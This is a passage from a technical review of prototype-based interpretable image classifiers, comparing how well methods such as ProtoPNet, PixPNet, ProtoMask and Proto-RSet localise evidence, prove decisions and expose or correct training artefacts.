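| Zhu and colleagues' model | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

Zhu and colleagues' model leads on every measure except consistency, where the 2022 model is slightly ahead. On two other transformer backbones, TesNet had the highest consistency with five prototypes. The main gains of Zhu and colleagues' model are therefore that its prototypes cover different parts of the bird and stay on those parts under noise.

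Much of the consistency comes from the backbone and from removing the background. Before fine-tuning, the clustered prototypes already had a consistency of 63.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. Consistency fell to 28.4% when the background was left in.

These results also weaken Huang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their own table, that more accurate prototype models generally have more consistent prototypes. ProtoPNet on DINOv2 classifies 88.2% of the photographs correctly, but almost none of its prototypes stay on one part. Deformable ProtoPNet has a consistency of 2.8% but a stability of 80.4%, and empty boxes may explain the difference. In Zhu and colleagues' example pictures, ProtoPNet's strongest matches on this backbone mostly lie on the background. If the deformable model's matches do too, many of its boxes would stay empty when noise is added.

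Two methods from 2026 offer less direct evidence about parts. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each species a few fixed slots in the network's output and trains the whole model with only the ordinary classification loss. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the slots compete for each cell. A species' score is highest when all its slots respond equally, which encourages the network to find several pieces of evidence.

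The loss would be the same if the beak activated slot 1 in one photograph and slot 2 in the next, so any consistency has to come from the network's shared weights. Carretero and colleagues report leading accuracy on most of their five datasets, and cite qualitative results as evidence that the slots align with distinct parts. ProtoQuant's results on the misalignment benchmark don't settle the question either, because a match can be perfectly stable on something that no one would recognise as a body part.

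### The same network with two different scores

The consistency score depends on both the prototype and where the 72-pixel box is placed. Carmichael and colleagues scored each of their networks twice, once with the box placed by upsampling and once with it placed by receptive fields. They kept the 72-pixel size so that their scores could be compared with earlier ones.

| Backbone | Consistency, upsampling, % | Consistency, receptive fields, % | Stability, upsampling, % | Stability, receptive fields, % |
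|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 44.1 | 69.5 | 42.4 | 51.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 42.7 | 62.0 |

Redrawing the region changed the VGG-16's consistency by 25 points, more than the gap between most of the models in the 2022 table. The ResNet-50's consistency fell, so redrawing doesn't raise every network's score. A low score can therefore mean either that the prototype matches different parts in different images or that the box misses the part the prototype matched.

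Carmichael and colleagues also criticise the box's fixed size, which takes no account of how much of the image a network's cells can depend on. Cropping also changes how much of the bird the box covers. If a bird is 112 pixels wide in a full photograph, the box spans 64 per cent of its width, but if the photograph is cropped so that the bird fills all 224 pixels, the box spans only 32 per cent and will usually contain fewer parts. Under the consistency formula as Huang and colleagues write it, a prototype for the left wing can't be consistent if that wing is out of sight in more than a fifth of the photographs. Carmichael and colleagues' version takes visibility into account.

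### What people see in the patches

Checking whether a patch makes sense to a person takes more than annotated parts. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test to judge prototypes from images of birds, cars and a small set of cats and dogs. In one task, workers saw two prototypes and chose which marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject, or answered "both" or "none". In another, they judged in the same way whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new image showed the same thing.

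The figures below show the percentage the workers accepted. SPARROW is a variant of ProtoPNet trained to give each prototype a narrower meaning.

| Model | Prototype is clear | Match resembles the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |

Even for TesNet, whose prototypes nearly always made sense on their own, people saw a resemblance in fewer than half of the matches. The matches involved the most important prototypes for each decision, so weak matches with little effect on the result can't explain the low figures.

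Deformable prototypes did slightly worse than ProtoPNet's rigid ones on both questions. When workers had to choose between the two models, they preferred ProtoPNet's prototypes in 69% of pairs and its matches in 60%. This counts against the hope that movable parts make explanations easier to read, but the test may have been slightly unfair. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the area where a heat map exceeded 70%, because ProtoPNet's rectangles sometimes included parts of the subject that the heat map did not cover. This outline seems to have replaced the separate small boxes that are supposed to show each part of a deformable prototype.

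The ratings and the consistency scores rank some models very differently. ProtoTree has the lowest consistency in the 2022 table, but its prototypes were rated second clearest. Deformable ProtoPNet has more than twice ProtoPNet's consistency but lower ratings. Differences in backbone and dataset may explain some of this. The clarity question also doesn't test consistency, so a prototype that clearly shows a beak can rate well even if it matches wings in other photographs.

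In a third task, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for an image, each with a class number and a relative confidence, and guessed the model's prediction. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 89.9% for Deformable ProtoPNet, but only 48.8% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes. A worker could do well on this task by counting the class numbers, even if none of the patches looked alike to them.

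The matches may look so unconvincing because the network doesn't need a close resemblance to classify an image correctly. Davoodi and colleagues noted in passing that a TesNet trained on seven kinds of cats and dogs, with a single prototype for each, classified about 88% of the images correctly, although its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. To classify a fox correctly, the network only needs some patch of the image to be closer to the fox prototype than any patch is to the prototypes for wolves and cats.

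## Can a model guarantee which region a decision rests on?

Tests on sample photographs can expose a misleading box, but passing them doesn't guarantee that the box will be right for every image. Some models provide that guarantee through their architecture, which prevents distant pixels from affecting a match. For others, a program can prove that a list of facts about an image's feature map determines the decision, whatever else the map contains.

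### Showing the whole receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet, a relative of ProtoPNet that shows the receptive field of the best-matching cell instead of a percentile box. No pixel outside that field can change how well the cell matches the prototype. This limit holds whatever weights the network learns, whereas the alignment loss only trains a network to rely less on the surroundings.

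An algorithm called FunctionalRF finds the fields by going through the network's operations in order. Each pixel's field contains only that pixel, and every later value's field combines the fields of all the values that feed into it. The algorithm also handles networks whose layers branch and rejoin.

The heat map uses the same fields and gives each pixel the highest score of any cell whose field contains it. Suppose one cell scores 4 and its field covers pixel columns 1 to 76, while its neighbour scores 6 and covers columns 17 to 92 of the same rows. Columns 1 to 16 get a 4 and columns 17 to 92 get a 6.

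Such a map gives thousands of pixels the same value, but the pixel-restoring test needs a ranking. Carmichael and colleagues therefore multiply each score by a bell curve centred on the field. The curve is so wide that a pixel halfway along one edge of the field keeps 88 per cent of the central value. The ranking within a field comes from a general assumption about receptive fields, so the map doesn't show which of those pixels this particular network used.

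The guarantee also applies to only one cell at a time. A prototype's score is the maximum over all cells, so a change outside the field can't lower it, but could raise it by creating a better match elsewhere. Such a change could also raise or lower other prototypes' scores, and so change the predicted species.

### What small fields cost

A receptive field that covers the whole photograph can't guarantee which region a decision rests on, so PixPNet also needs a backbone with small receptive fields. Carmichael and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, cut each one off at several depths, added a simple classifier and trained it briefly on a small subset of ImageNet. They chose PixPNet's backbones from the versions that no alternative beat on both receptive field size and accuracy.

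The table gives results on full CUB photographs. The mean receptive field is the share of the image that an average cell can depend on.

| Backbone and last layer kept | Mean receptive field, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, fourth pooling | 8.3 | 72.9 |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling | 33.5 | 78.1 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5 | 79.8 |
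| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| ResNeXt, third block | 100 | 81.8 |

In the most accurate version, each cell can depend on every pixel by the paper's own measure, so a correct box would enclose the whole photograph. The paper's comparison still groups this version with those that "truly localize" to parts of an object. The VGG-16 version has 79.8% accuracy, and its average field covers half the photograph, which is also large for a part.

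The VGG-13 cut at its fourth pooling layer is a stronger example. Each of its cells depends on a square of at most 76 by 76 pixels, about a third of the photograph's width. Its accuracy of 75.3% is 6.5 points below that of the best version, but within the 72.7% to 75.7% range that Chen and colleagues reported for single ProtoPNets on full photographs. The loss in accuracy looks much larger when compared with the 86.2% that Willard and colleagues later reached.

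The loss in accuracy also depends on the task. Reducing the mean field from about 70% to 16% lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on photographs of cars, from 86.4% to 80.1%, and by 3.7 points on birds. Some of the loss comes from having fewer layers, not only from the smaller field. A ResNet-18 cut early enough to have a mean field of 15.4% reached only 57.2% on CUB, nearly 20 points less than the VGG-16 with almost the same field size.

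PixPNet also shortens the rest of the explanation by replacing ProtoPNet's last layer with a plain sum of each species' ten scores. Fully explaining one species' total takes 4,000 numbers in ProtoPNet (2,000 scores and 2,000 weights) and ten in PixPNet. In the reported settings, the cluster and separation losses have a weight of zero, so classification alone shapes the prototypes.

Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that the right field size depends on the application. A single size has to work for both an eye and a wing, and they suggest combining several sizes in future models.

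### When the evidence is tiny

Much smaller receptive fields can work if the evidence itself is small. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) used a model called Proto-BagNet to look for drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 by 496 pixels. Its BagNet backbone uses many 1 by 1 convolutions, which keep each cell's field to 33 by 33 pixels, less than half of one per cent of the scan.

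Each of the ten prototypes is scored by averaging over its five best-matching cells, so all the scores come from at most 50 small squares, or 22 per cent of the scan. When Djoumessi and colleagues masked everything else, the AUROC changed by only 0.0002, so the displayed squares contained practically everything needed for the classification. When they also masked the squares that matched disease prototypes, the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 on average in scans that showed drusen.

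Accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 99.8% for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50. On the 498 test scans, that is about 16 mistakes instead of one. A BagNet without prototypes reached 98.8%, so more than half of the drop in accuracy may come from the prototype layer and its extra training terms.

Djoumessi and colleagues also applied ProtoPNet's percentile-box method to their own model, and the box surrounded almost the entire retina because high scores occurred all along it. A small receptive field doesn't help users if the drawing method doesn't account for it.

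### Segmenting the photograph first

*ProtoMask* keeps a deep backbone but limits what goes into it. A segmentation model first proposes masks for regions such as the bird, its head or a branch. The program crops the rectangle around each mask, enlarges the crop and passes it separately through a ResNet-50 to get one vector. A prototype's score is its similarity to the best-matching crop, and projection ties each prototype to a single crop from a training photograph.

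A pixel outside a crop can't affect that crop's vector, however deep the network is. But the rectangle around a head also contains whatever lies behind the head. The guarantee also holds only as long as the crops stay the same. The segmentation model takes the whole photograph as input, so a change to the tail or the sky could in principle shift or remove the head's mask.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with masks from two segmentation models, SAM2 and SLIT. All the classifiers use a ResNet-50 and a shared training routine that was not the best for every model. ProtoMask works from full photographs, so the rows for full photographs are the fairer comparison.

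| Model | Birds (CUB) | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask, SAM2 masks | 73.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| ProtoMask, SLIT masks | 60.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| ProtoPNet, full photographs | 63.5 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| ProtoPNet, cropped to the object | 68.6 | 75.2 | 81.9 |
| PIP-Net, full photographs | 71.8 | 73.7 | 82.2 |
| PIP-Net, cropped to the object | 74.4 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

With SAM2's masks, ProtoMask's accuracy is 7 to 10 points higher than ProtoPNet's on full photographs. But SAM2's masks can overlap, and one may cover the entire bird, so this result doesn't show that isolated parts are enough to recognise a bird. With SLIT's masks, which are finer and never overlap, ProtoMask's accuracy falls below ProtoPNet's on all three datasets.

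The guarantee still holds when the segmentation is poor, but it can become useless. If no mask separates the head from the body, the network never receives the head as a separate input, and a head prototype has to match a larger crop or a different region. The program also keeps only the largest masks, 11 per bird photograph with SAM2 and 8 with SLIT, so small details may be lost.

This seems to happen often. The researchers estimate that masks with the same meaning recur in only 9.0% of a species' photographs with SAM2 and 7.5% with SLIT. The prototypes' part consistency was about 6%, compared with 47% for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs. The regions for an image's five strongest prototypes also largely overlapped. The researchers think that only large masks, such as those covering the whole bird, recurred reliably enough for prototypes to learn. A user then knows that the evidence came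 from inside the crop, but not which part of the bird mattered.

### Adding up separate patches

A fixed grid avoids segmentation errors. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) divides a 512-by-512-pixel chest X-ray into 64 squares and runs each one separately through the same network. The network scores each square for every finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and the average of the 64 scores determines the diagnosis. The model has no prototypes, so it can't show a similar patch from a training image, but it shows very clearly which locations contributed to the diagnosis.

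A square that scores 32 for a finding adds exactly 0.5 to the average, and changing any other square doesn't affect that contribution. In a B-cos network, however, removing one input can change the contributions of the others.

On ten findings, the average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same network given the whole X-ray. On all 14 findings, it was 0.902, compared with 0.911. Pneumonia had the largest drop, with an AUROC of 0.815 for squares 64 pixels wide and 0.906 for squares 256 pixels wide. Larger squares give the network more context but make the explanation coarser.

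The average can add evidence from distant squares, but it can't represent a sign that only counts together with another sign elsewhere. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often involves both an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs. They also tried the patch model on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC. After 30 rounds of training, its AUROC was 0.959, against 0.974 for the whole-image network. They call the gap slightly larger than on X-rays, but the patch model found only 64% of the objects present, compared with 81% for the whole-image network, so the loss of context can matter a good deal.

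The guarantee applies to the coarse map of 64 raw scores. Wienholt and colleagues also make smoother maps by shifting the X-ray many times and averaging the results. These are nicer to look at, but they include scores from shifted images that weren't used in the diagnosis. Even a raw map can't isolate a bias that affects the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's machines, because that bias changes the score of every square. It also doesn't explain what inside a square produced the score.

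The maps can still expose a shortcut. In one X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, the map traced a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition.

Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on the same X-rays with the default settings. ProtoPNet did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.502, and PIP-Net gave usable predictions for only two of the 14 labels. ProtoPNet probably failed partly because its separation loss assumes one class per image, while a single X-ray may show several findings. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how well a prototype model designed for this task could do.

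### Facts that settle a decision

In all these models, the architecture limits which pixels can affect a match, but doesn't tell the user which matches are enough to decide the class. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, address that question with proofs. An abductive latent explanation is a list of facts about an image's feature map that forces the network's decision:

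for every image x, if the facts are true of x's feature map, the network assigns x to class c

Here c is the class the network chose for the original image. The facts can be prototype scores, or distances between particular cells and prototypes. A list is subset-minimal if removing any one fact makes the guarantee fail, though a different list might still be shorter.

Earlier researchers looked for sets of pixels that guarantee the model's decision. Proving that a set does so generally requires a computationally heavy search by a solver, which becomes impractical for large networks. Soria and colleagues start from the feature map instead. Only a few simple steps separate it from the decision, so they don't need a solver.

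Their example has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. A photograph produces these scores:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses royal. If the display shows only the strongest match, the user sees a royal's beak with a score of 8, which looks convincing. Another photograph could have scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. Its strongest match and that match's score would be the same, but the totals would be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network would choose emperor. The strongest match therefore can't be the full reason for the decision.

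The simplest algorithm keeps adding scores until no such counterexample is possible:

1. Add the highest prototype score that isn't yet on the list.
2. Assume that every score not on the list lies somewhere between 0 and the lowest score on the list.
3. For each rival class, give the unknown scores the values that help that rival most.
4. Stop if the original class still wins every time. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

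With only the royal's beak on the list, the other four scores could be anything from 0 to 8. The worst case for royal is 8 for the first three prototypes and 0 for the crest, which gives emperor 216 and royal 120. Next, the algorithm adds the emperor's neck patch, with its score of 3. The remaining scores can now be at most 3, and the worst case gives emperor 81 and royal 95. Royal wins even in that case, so these two scores are enough to guarantee the decision.

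The second fact matters because it sets a low upper limit on everything the list leaves out. A display that showed only the evidence for the winning species would omit this fact, because it is not evidence for a royal penguin.

### Using distances between prototypes

Other versions of the method use a single cell's distance from one prototype to limit its distance from the others. This works because the positions of all the prototypes are fixed after training. Suppose a cell is 0.5 from prototype A, and A is 3 from prototype B. By the triangle inequality, the cell must be between 2.5 and 3.5 from B. In ProtoPNet's formula, which uses squared distance, the cell's score for B is then at most about 0.15, which is too low for a good match.

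A second known distance further narrows the possible positions of the cell's vector. Each distance places the vector on a sphere around a prototype, so two distances place it where two spheres meet. If both spheres have a radius of 5 and their centres are 8 apart, they meet in a ring with a radius of 3. The algorithm encloses this ring in a new sphere of radius 3, which it uses to bound the vector's distances to all other prototypes.

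The program adds facts until the original class wins in the worst case, then tries to remove them one at a time. Its limits are conservative and allow for feature maps that no real photograph would produce. The guarantee therefore holds, but the list may contain facts that a more precise method could leave out.

### How long the lists are

Soria and colleagues computed explanations for ProtoPNets trained on several datasets. The table gives the average number of facts, first for correct predictions and then for wrong ones. The last column covers five random images per class, except for CIFAR-10.

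| Dataset | Prototype scores | Cell distances, triangle method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37 / 62 | 7 / 19 |
| Oxford Flowers | 194 / 526 | 395 / 974 |
| Oxford Pets | 68 / 123 | 749 / 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 / 141 | 992 / 31,634 |
| CUB | 217 / 352 | 671 / 98,000 |

A correct prediction on CUB needs 217 of the model's 2,000 prototype scores on average, far more than the ten that an ordinary explanation might show. For wrong predictions, the triangle method needs 98,000 distances, which is every combination of the 2,000 prototypes and 49 cells. Soria and colleagues accept that nobody could read such a list, but they take its length as a finding that the networks' decisions really do depend on many small comparisons.

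They also conclude that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading. The averages don't establish this, at least for cars, where many images could need fewer than ten even though the average is 12. The standard is also strict. The worst case might be a picture that strongly resembles dozens of species at once, and an explanation that fails only for such a picture could still be useful for ordinary photographs.

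Wrong predictions have longer lists throughout the table, so length could serve as a warning sign. A narrow lead for the predicted class would make the list longer, since it takes more facts to rule out every way of reversing the prediction.

It can take fewer distances than scores to determine a prediction. On CIFAR-10, where the feature map has only one cell, about seven distances are enough to determine a correct prediction. With 49 cells, the program has to limit what each cell might match, and the lists grow quickly.

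### Shorter lists in other architectures

The original method relied on straight-line distance, which many newer prototype models don't use. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended it to PIP-Net, ProtoPool, models that use cosine similarity, and models whose prototypes have a learned spread. For cosine similarity, the triangle inequality applies to angles. If a cell is 30 degrees from prototype A, and A is 80 degrees from prototype B, the cell must be between 50 and 110 degrees from B.

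The limits are especially simple for PIP-Net. Its scores in each cell add up to 1, so if one prototype has 0.9, all the others together have 0.1. Most weights in its last layer are zero and none are negative. The program can therefore begin with the few prototypes that count towards the predicted class and use 1 as the upper limit for every other score.

The following table gives the average number of prototype scores needed on CUB.

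| Model | Accuracy, % | Scores needed | Share of all prototypes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 | 2.3 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 2.9 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | 30.5 |
| Prototypes with a learned spread | 81.4 | 95 | 4.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 15.7 |

A short list evidently doesn't require a less accurate model, since TesNet has the highest accuracy and the second-shortest lists. List lengths vary widely between images. PIP-Net's average 18 with a standard deviation of 38, so most of its lists are probably much shorter than 18 and a few are very long.

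Figures from Soria and colleagues suggest that TesNet has shorter lists than PIP-Net on Oxford Pets, although their paper says PIP-Net has the shortest on all three of its datasets. TesNet needs 4.4% of its prototypes, which is about 16 if it has ten for each of the 37 breeds, compared with 30 for PIP-Net's best method. The broader advice to use few weights and no negative ones still seems sensible, because it leaves fewer ways for an unlisted prototype to change the result.

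Long computing times limit the use of cell-based methods. On CUB, ProtoPNet's lists of scores took about a second each, but the sphere method averaged 41 minutes. For TesNet and the prototypes with a learned spread, neither cell-based method finished within the time limit.

### From cells back to pixels

These proofs start from the feature map, so they don't show which pixels produced it. In a ResNet-50, every cell can depend on the whole image, so repainting the sky might change all the distances on the list. The proof would then no longer apply to the photograph, because it relies on those distances. Marking the listed cells on the photograph would repeat the original mistake of assuming that a cell's information comes only from the matching part of the image.

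PixPNet's receptive fields are small, so each cell depends only on a known square of pixels. But an explanation can involve so many cells that their squares cover the whole photograph. In the penguin example, the explanation depends on three other prototypes scoring no more than 3 anywhere, and checking this requires looking at every cell.

A proof about pixels becomes more realistic if it limits how much of the image can change. *PatchGuard* (2020) does this for classifiers without prototypes, as a defence against small stickers that an attacker might add to a scene. In one of the BagNets it uses, the cells have fields 17 pixels wide and lie 8 pixels apart. A sticker covering 2% of a photograph is about 32 pixels wide, so it can touch at most 6 by 6 cells. An extra stage of training hides the 6-by-6 block with the most evidence for the correct class. This significantly increased the share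 of images for which the program could prove that no such sticker would change the answer. In a VGG-16, whose fields are up to 212 pixels wide, one sticker in the middle of the photograph could affect all 49 cells.

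## What does a wrong region cost when the aim is to detect a pattern?

Suppose someone uses the highlighted regions to check whether a bird classifier has learned to recognise heads and wings, or only the branches on which a species tends to perch. A misplaced region can lead to two opposite mistakes. If the score comes from the head but the box lands on a branch, a sound model appears to rely on the background, which is a false alarm. The user can also miss an artefact, something that accompanies a class in the training photographs without belonging to the object. This happens when, for example, the score comes from a photographer's watermark but the box lands on the head.

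A false alarm may lead the user to discard a good prototype or distrust an accurate model. For example, most of ProtoTree's apparent background prototypes disappeared when Xu-Darme and colleagues changed only the pixel map. A missed artefact is usually more dangerous. The model can score well on test photographs that contain the same artefact and then fail on photographs that don't, even though its explanations looked fine.

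### A yellow square on the stop signs

Gautam and colleagues planted an artefact to see whether ProtoPNet's explanations would reveal it. They took video frames of road signs in five classes and added a yellow square resembling a sticky note to the bottom of some stop signs. In three versions of the training data, the square appeared on 100%, 50% or 20% of the stop signs. In a fourth version, it appeared on 15% of them, and the researchers labelled those signs as speed limits.

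For each version, they trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone and ten prototypes per class. They then looked at the network's own heat maps, removed the prototypes that seemed to have learned the square, and refitted the last layer's weights. The table shows the percentage of test stop signs classified correctly at each stage.

| Training data | Test signs | Original network | Suspect prototypes removed | Last layer refitted |
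|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | With square | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
| | Without square | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Square on half | With square | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Without square | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Square on 15%, labelled as speed limits | With square | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| | Without square | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |

When every training sign had the square, the network could hardly recognise a stop sign without it, but none of the ten heat maps clearly focused on the square. Two prototypes seemed to cover part of it, and removing both cut accuracy on signs with the square from 100% to 21.6%. Refitting the last layer, with the remaining prototypes unchanged, brought that accuracy back to 88.8%, while accuracy on signs without the square stayed at 38.2%. The gap of about 50 points means the other eight prototypes also carried information about the square.

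With the square on half of the signs, the heat maps often highlighted an area next to it, and again only two prototypes looked suspect. PRP relevance maps marked the square for all ten prototypes, though less strongly for three. Removing the two suspect prototypes left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%, which proves little by itself because those photographs also show a stop sign. The accuracy gap between signs with and without the square is more informative. It was 5.4 points at the start and 5.5 at the end.

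For the mislabelled signs, the heat maps pointed to a single speed-limit prototype. Removing it corrected the classification of very few stop signs, and the PRP maps showed that almost all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square.

PRP maps aren't always right, and Carmichael and colleagues found them worse than upsampling on one network. But the accuracy figures here don't depend on any map, and like the PRP maps, they indicate that the artefact had spread well beyond the prototypes that appeared affected.

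### Finding the affected photographs

Because the square's influence was spread across the prototypes, Gautam and colleagues proposed cleaning the training data instead. For each training photograph of the affected class, they compute one PRP map per prototype and treat the ten maps as ten views of the photograph. A clustering algorithm then divides the photographs into two groups, which should separate those with the artefact from those without it.

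Gautam and colleagues tried several algorithms on the three training sets in which only some signs had the square. Weighted multi-view spectral clustering put at least 97.4% of the photographs in the right group each time. A neural clustering method sorted the half-and-half set perfectly but reached only 78.6% on the mislabelled one. SpRAy, an earlier method that uses a single relevance map per photograph, reached 97.6% on the mislabelled set but only 72.9% when a fifth of the signs had the square, which is less than the 80% it would have scored by calling every photograph clean.

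The next step would be to delete the affected photographs and train a new network on the rest. The paper's main results cover the sorting but not the accuracy of this new network. Deletion also requires enough clean examples of each class, so it would fail if every photograph of a stop sign had a square.

Prototypes can reveal artefacts without any of these methods. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype for text in the upper right corner of hip X-rays. Another responded to casts and splints in ankle X-rays. Those X-rays came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the data. *Tell me why* (2025) describes a prototype that responded to lettering in photographs, such as signatures.

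A prototype like this is a good reason to inspect the data, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that the data are clean. The stop-sign network depended almost entirely on the square, even though none of its prototypes clearly showed it.

### Marking patches to forget or keep

Once users have found a bad prototype, they need a way to correct the model. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced ProtoPDebug, which works in rounds:

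1. For each prototype, the program shows the user the training images that activate it most, with heat maps.
2. If a match looks like an artefact, the user marks it. The program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the heat map's activation, runs the cut-out through the backbone and adds the result to a list of patches to forget.
3. If a match looks especially good, the user can add its patch to a list of patches to keep.
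4. The program fine-tunes the network and starts again, until the user finds no more artefacts.

Fine-tuning adds two terms to the usual training loss:

Forgetting loss = average, over classes, of the highest score between any prototype of the class and any patch it should forget

Remembering loss = minus the average, over classes, of the lowest score between any prototype of the class and any patch it should keep

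A user can forbid a patch for one class or all classes. Snow, for instance, may be a fair clue for "winter" but not for "wolf".

In a controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares on the training photographs of three of five bird species, but not on the test photographs. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. The annotation loss from IAIA-BL, the mammogram model, did not match it, even with a mask for every training image.

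Natural backgrounds took more work to correct. Bontempelli and colleagues chose five species for which ProtoPNet relied heavily on the surroundings. After the user rejected tree branches for one species, the network switched to a chain that also appeared in photographs of that species. The user accepted the prototypes after two rounds of correction, and the average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Activation precision, weighted by how strongly each pixel is activated, rose from about 0.7 to 0.88, but as with IAIA-BL, it measures only where the high scores lie.

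### A medical case: COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Artefacts are a serious problem in medical images because hospitals use different equipment and leave different marks on X-rays, and a network can learn those differences instead of the disease. Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on a collection known for this problem, with 250 training X-rays positive for COVID-19 and 7,390 that showed no disease. The test X-rays, 597 positive and 1,147 negative, came from other collections.

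The ordinary ProtoPNet reached an F1 of 0.26 on the test X-rays. Marking patches to forget and patches to keep, over several rounds, raised it to 0.54. The patches to keep mattered because artefacts were so common that the network had difficulty learning other features.

Doubling the F1 is a large improvement, but the corrected model was still far from useful. If the F1 is for the positive class, labelling every test X-ray as COVID-19 would have scored 0.51. A user who saw only acceptable prototypes after the correction could easily overestimate how well the network had learned to detect the disease.

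### When the correction targets the wrong pixels

ProtoPDebug cuts its patches from the upsampled heat map, so any error in the map carries over to the patches. Suppose a prototype's score comes from a coloured square, but the box lands on the water beside it. The user marks the water, and the program trains the network to forget it. If the squared distance between the prototype and the water patch is 3, their score is only about 0.29, so the forgetting loss has very little to reduce and the prototype can go on using the square.

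If the box is too large and contains both the yellow square and part of the word "STOP", the correction may also discourage the network from using the lettering. If the box shows only the lettering but the score comes from the square, the user has no reason to mark anything.

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method built on PIP-Net for correcting prototypes that mix several things, such as a bird's head and its throat. The user sorts some of a prototype's patches into two groups, and the program copies the part of the network that produces the prototype's score. It then trains the original to respond to one group and the copy to respond to the other, keeping everything else fixed. This can make a mixed prototype easier to understand, but the user still sorts the patches by what they appear to show.

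### Searching for a model without the prototype

ProtoPDebug has to fine-tune the network after every round. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* avoids this with Proto-RSet, a method that finds many almost equally accurate models in advance and lets the user choose among them. (A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform about equally well on a task.)

Proto-RSet keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and varies only the last layer's weights. Near the best weights w*, the extra loss from using other weights w is approximately

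½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. All the weights that keep the extra loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which corresponds to slicing the ellipsoid with a flat plane. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no model in the set can do without that prototype, and the program warns the user.

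As an example with two prototypes, let the best weights be 3 and 2, and let the extra loss for weights a and b be

(a − 3)² + (b − 2)² + 1.6(a − 3)(b − 2)

with a limit of 4. Setting a to zero and leaving b at 2 costs 9, which is too much. But if b rises to 4.4, the cost is only 3.24, so an acceptable model without the first prototype exists. The same thing happens in real models. In one bird classifier, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

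The method is fast because it is restricted to the last layer. Across three datasets and six backbones, computing the set took less than 20 minutes once the original ProtoPNet was ready, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Accuracy held up when the researchers removed up to 100 prototypes at random.

Thirty-one people recruited online also tested Proto-RSet. The training photographs of 100 bird species had coloured squares, a different colour for each species. The participants had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The table compares methods on the prototypes the participants chose to remove. Its times cover computation only.

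| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in validation accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Set weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Set weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |

ProtoPDebug produced a gain on average, but its results had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so some of its corrected models were much worse than the original. Proto-RSet's results varied by only 0.7 points.

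The participants all judged the same model but disagreed widely about what to remove, rejecting 80.8 prototypes on average with a standard deviation of 44.6. Some must have removed many harmless prototypes, left many harmful ones in place, or both.

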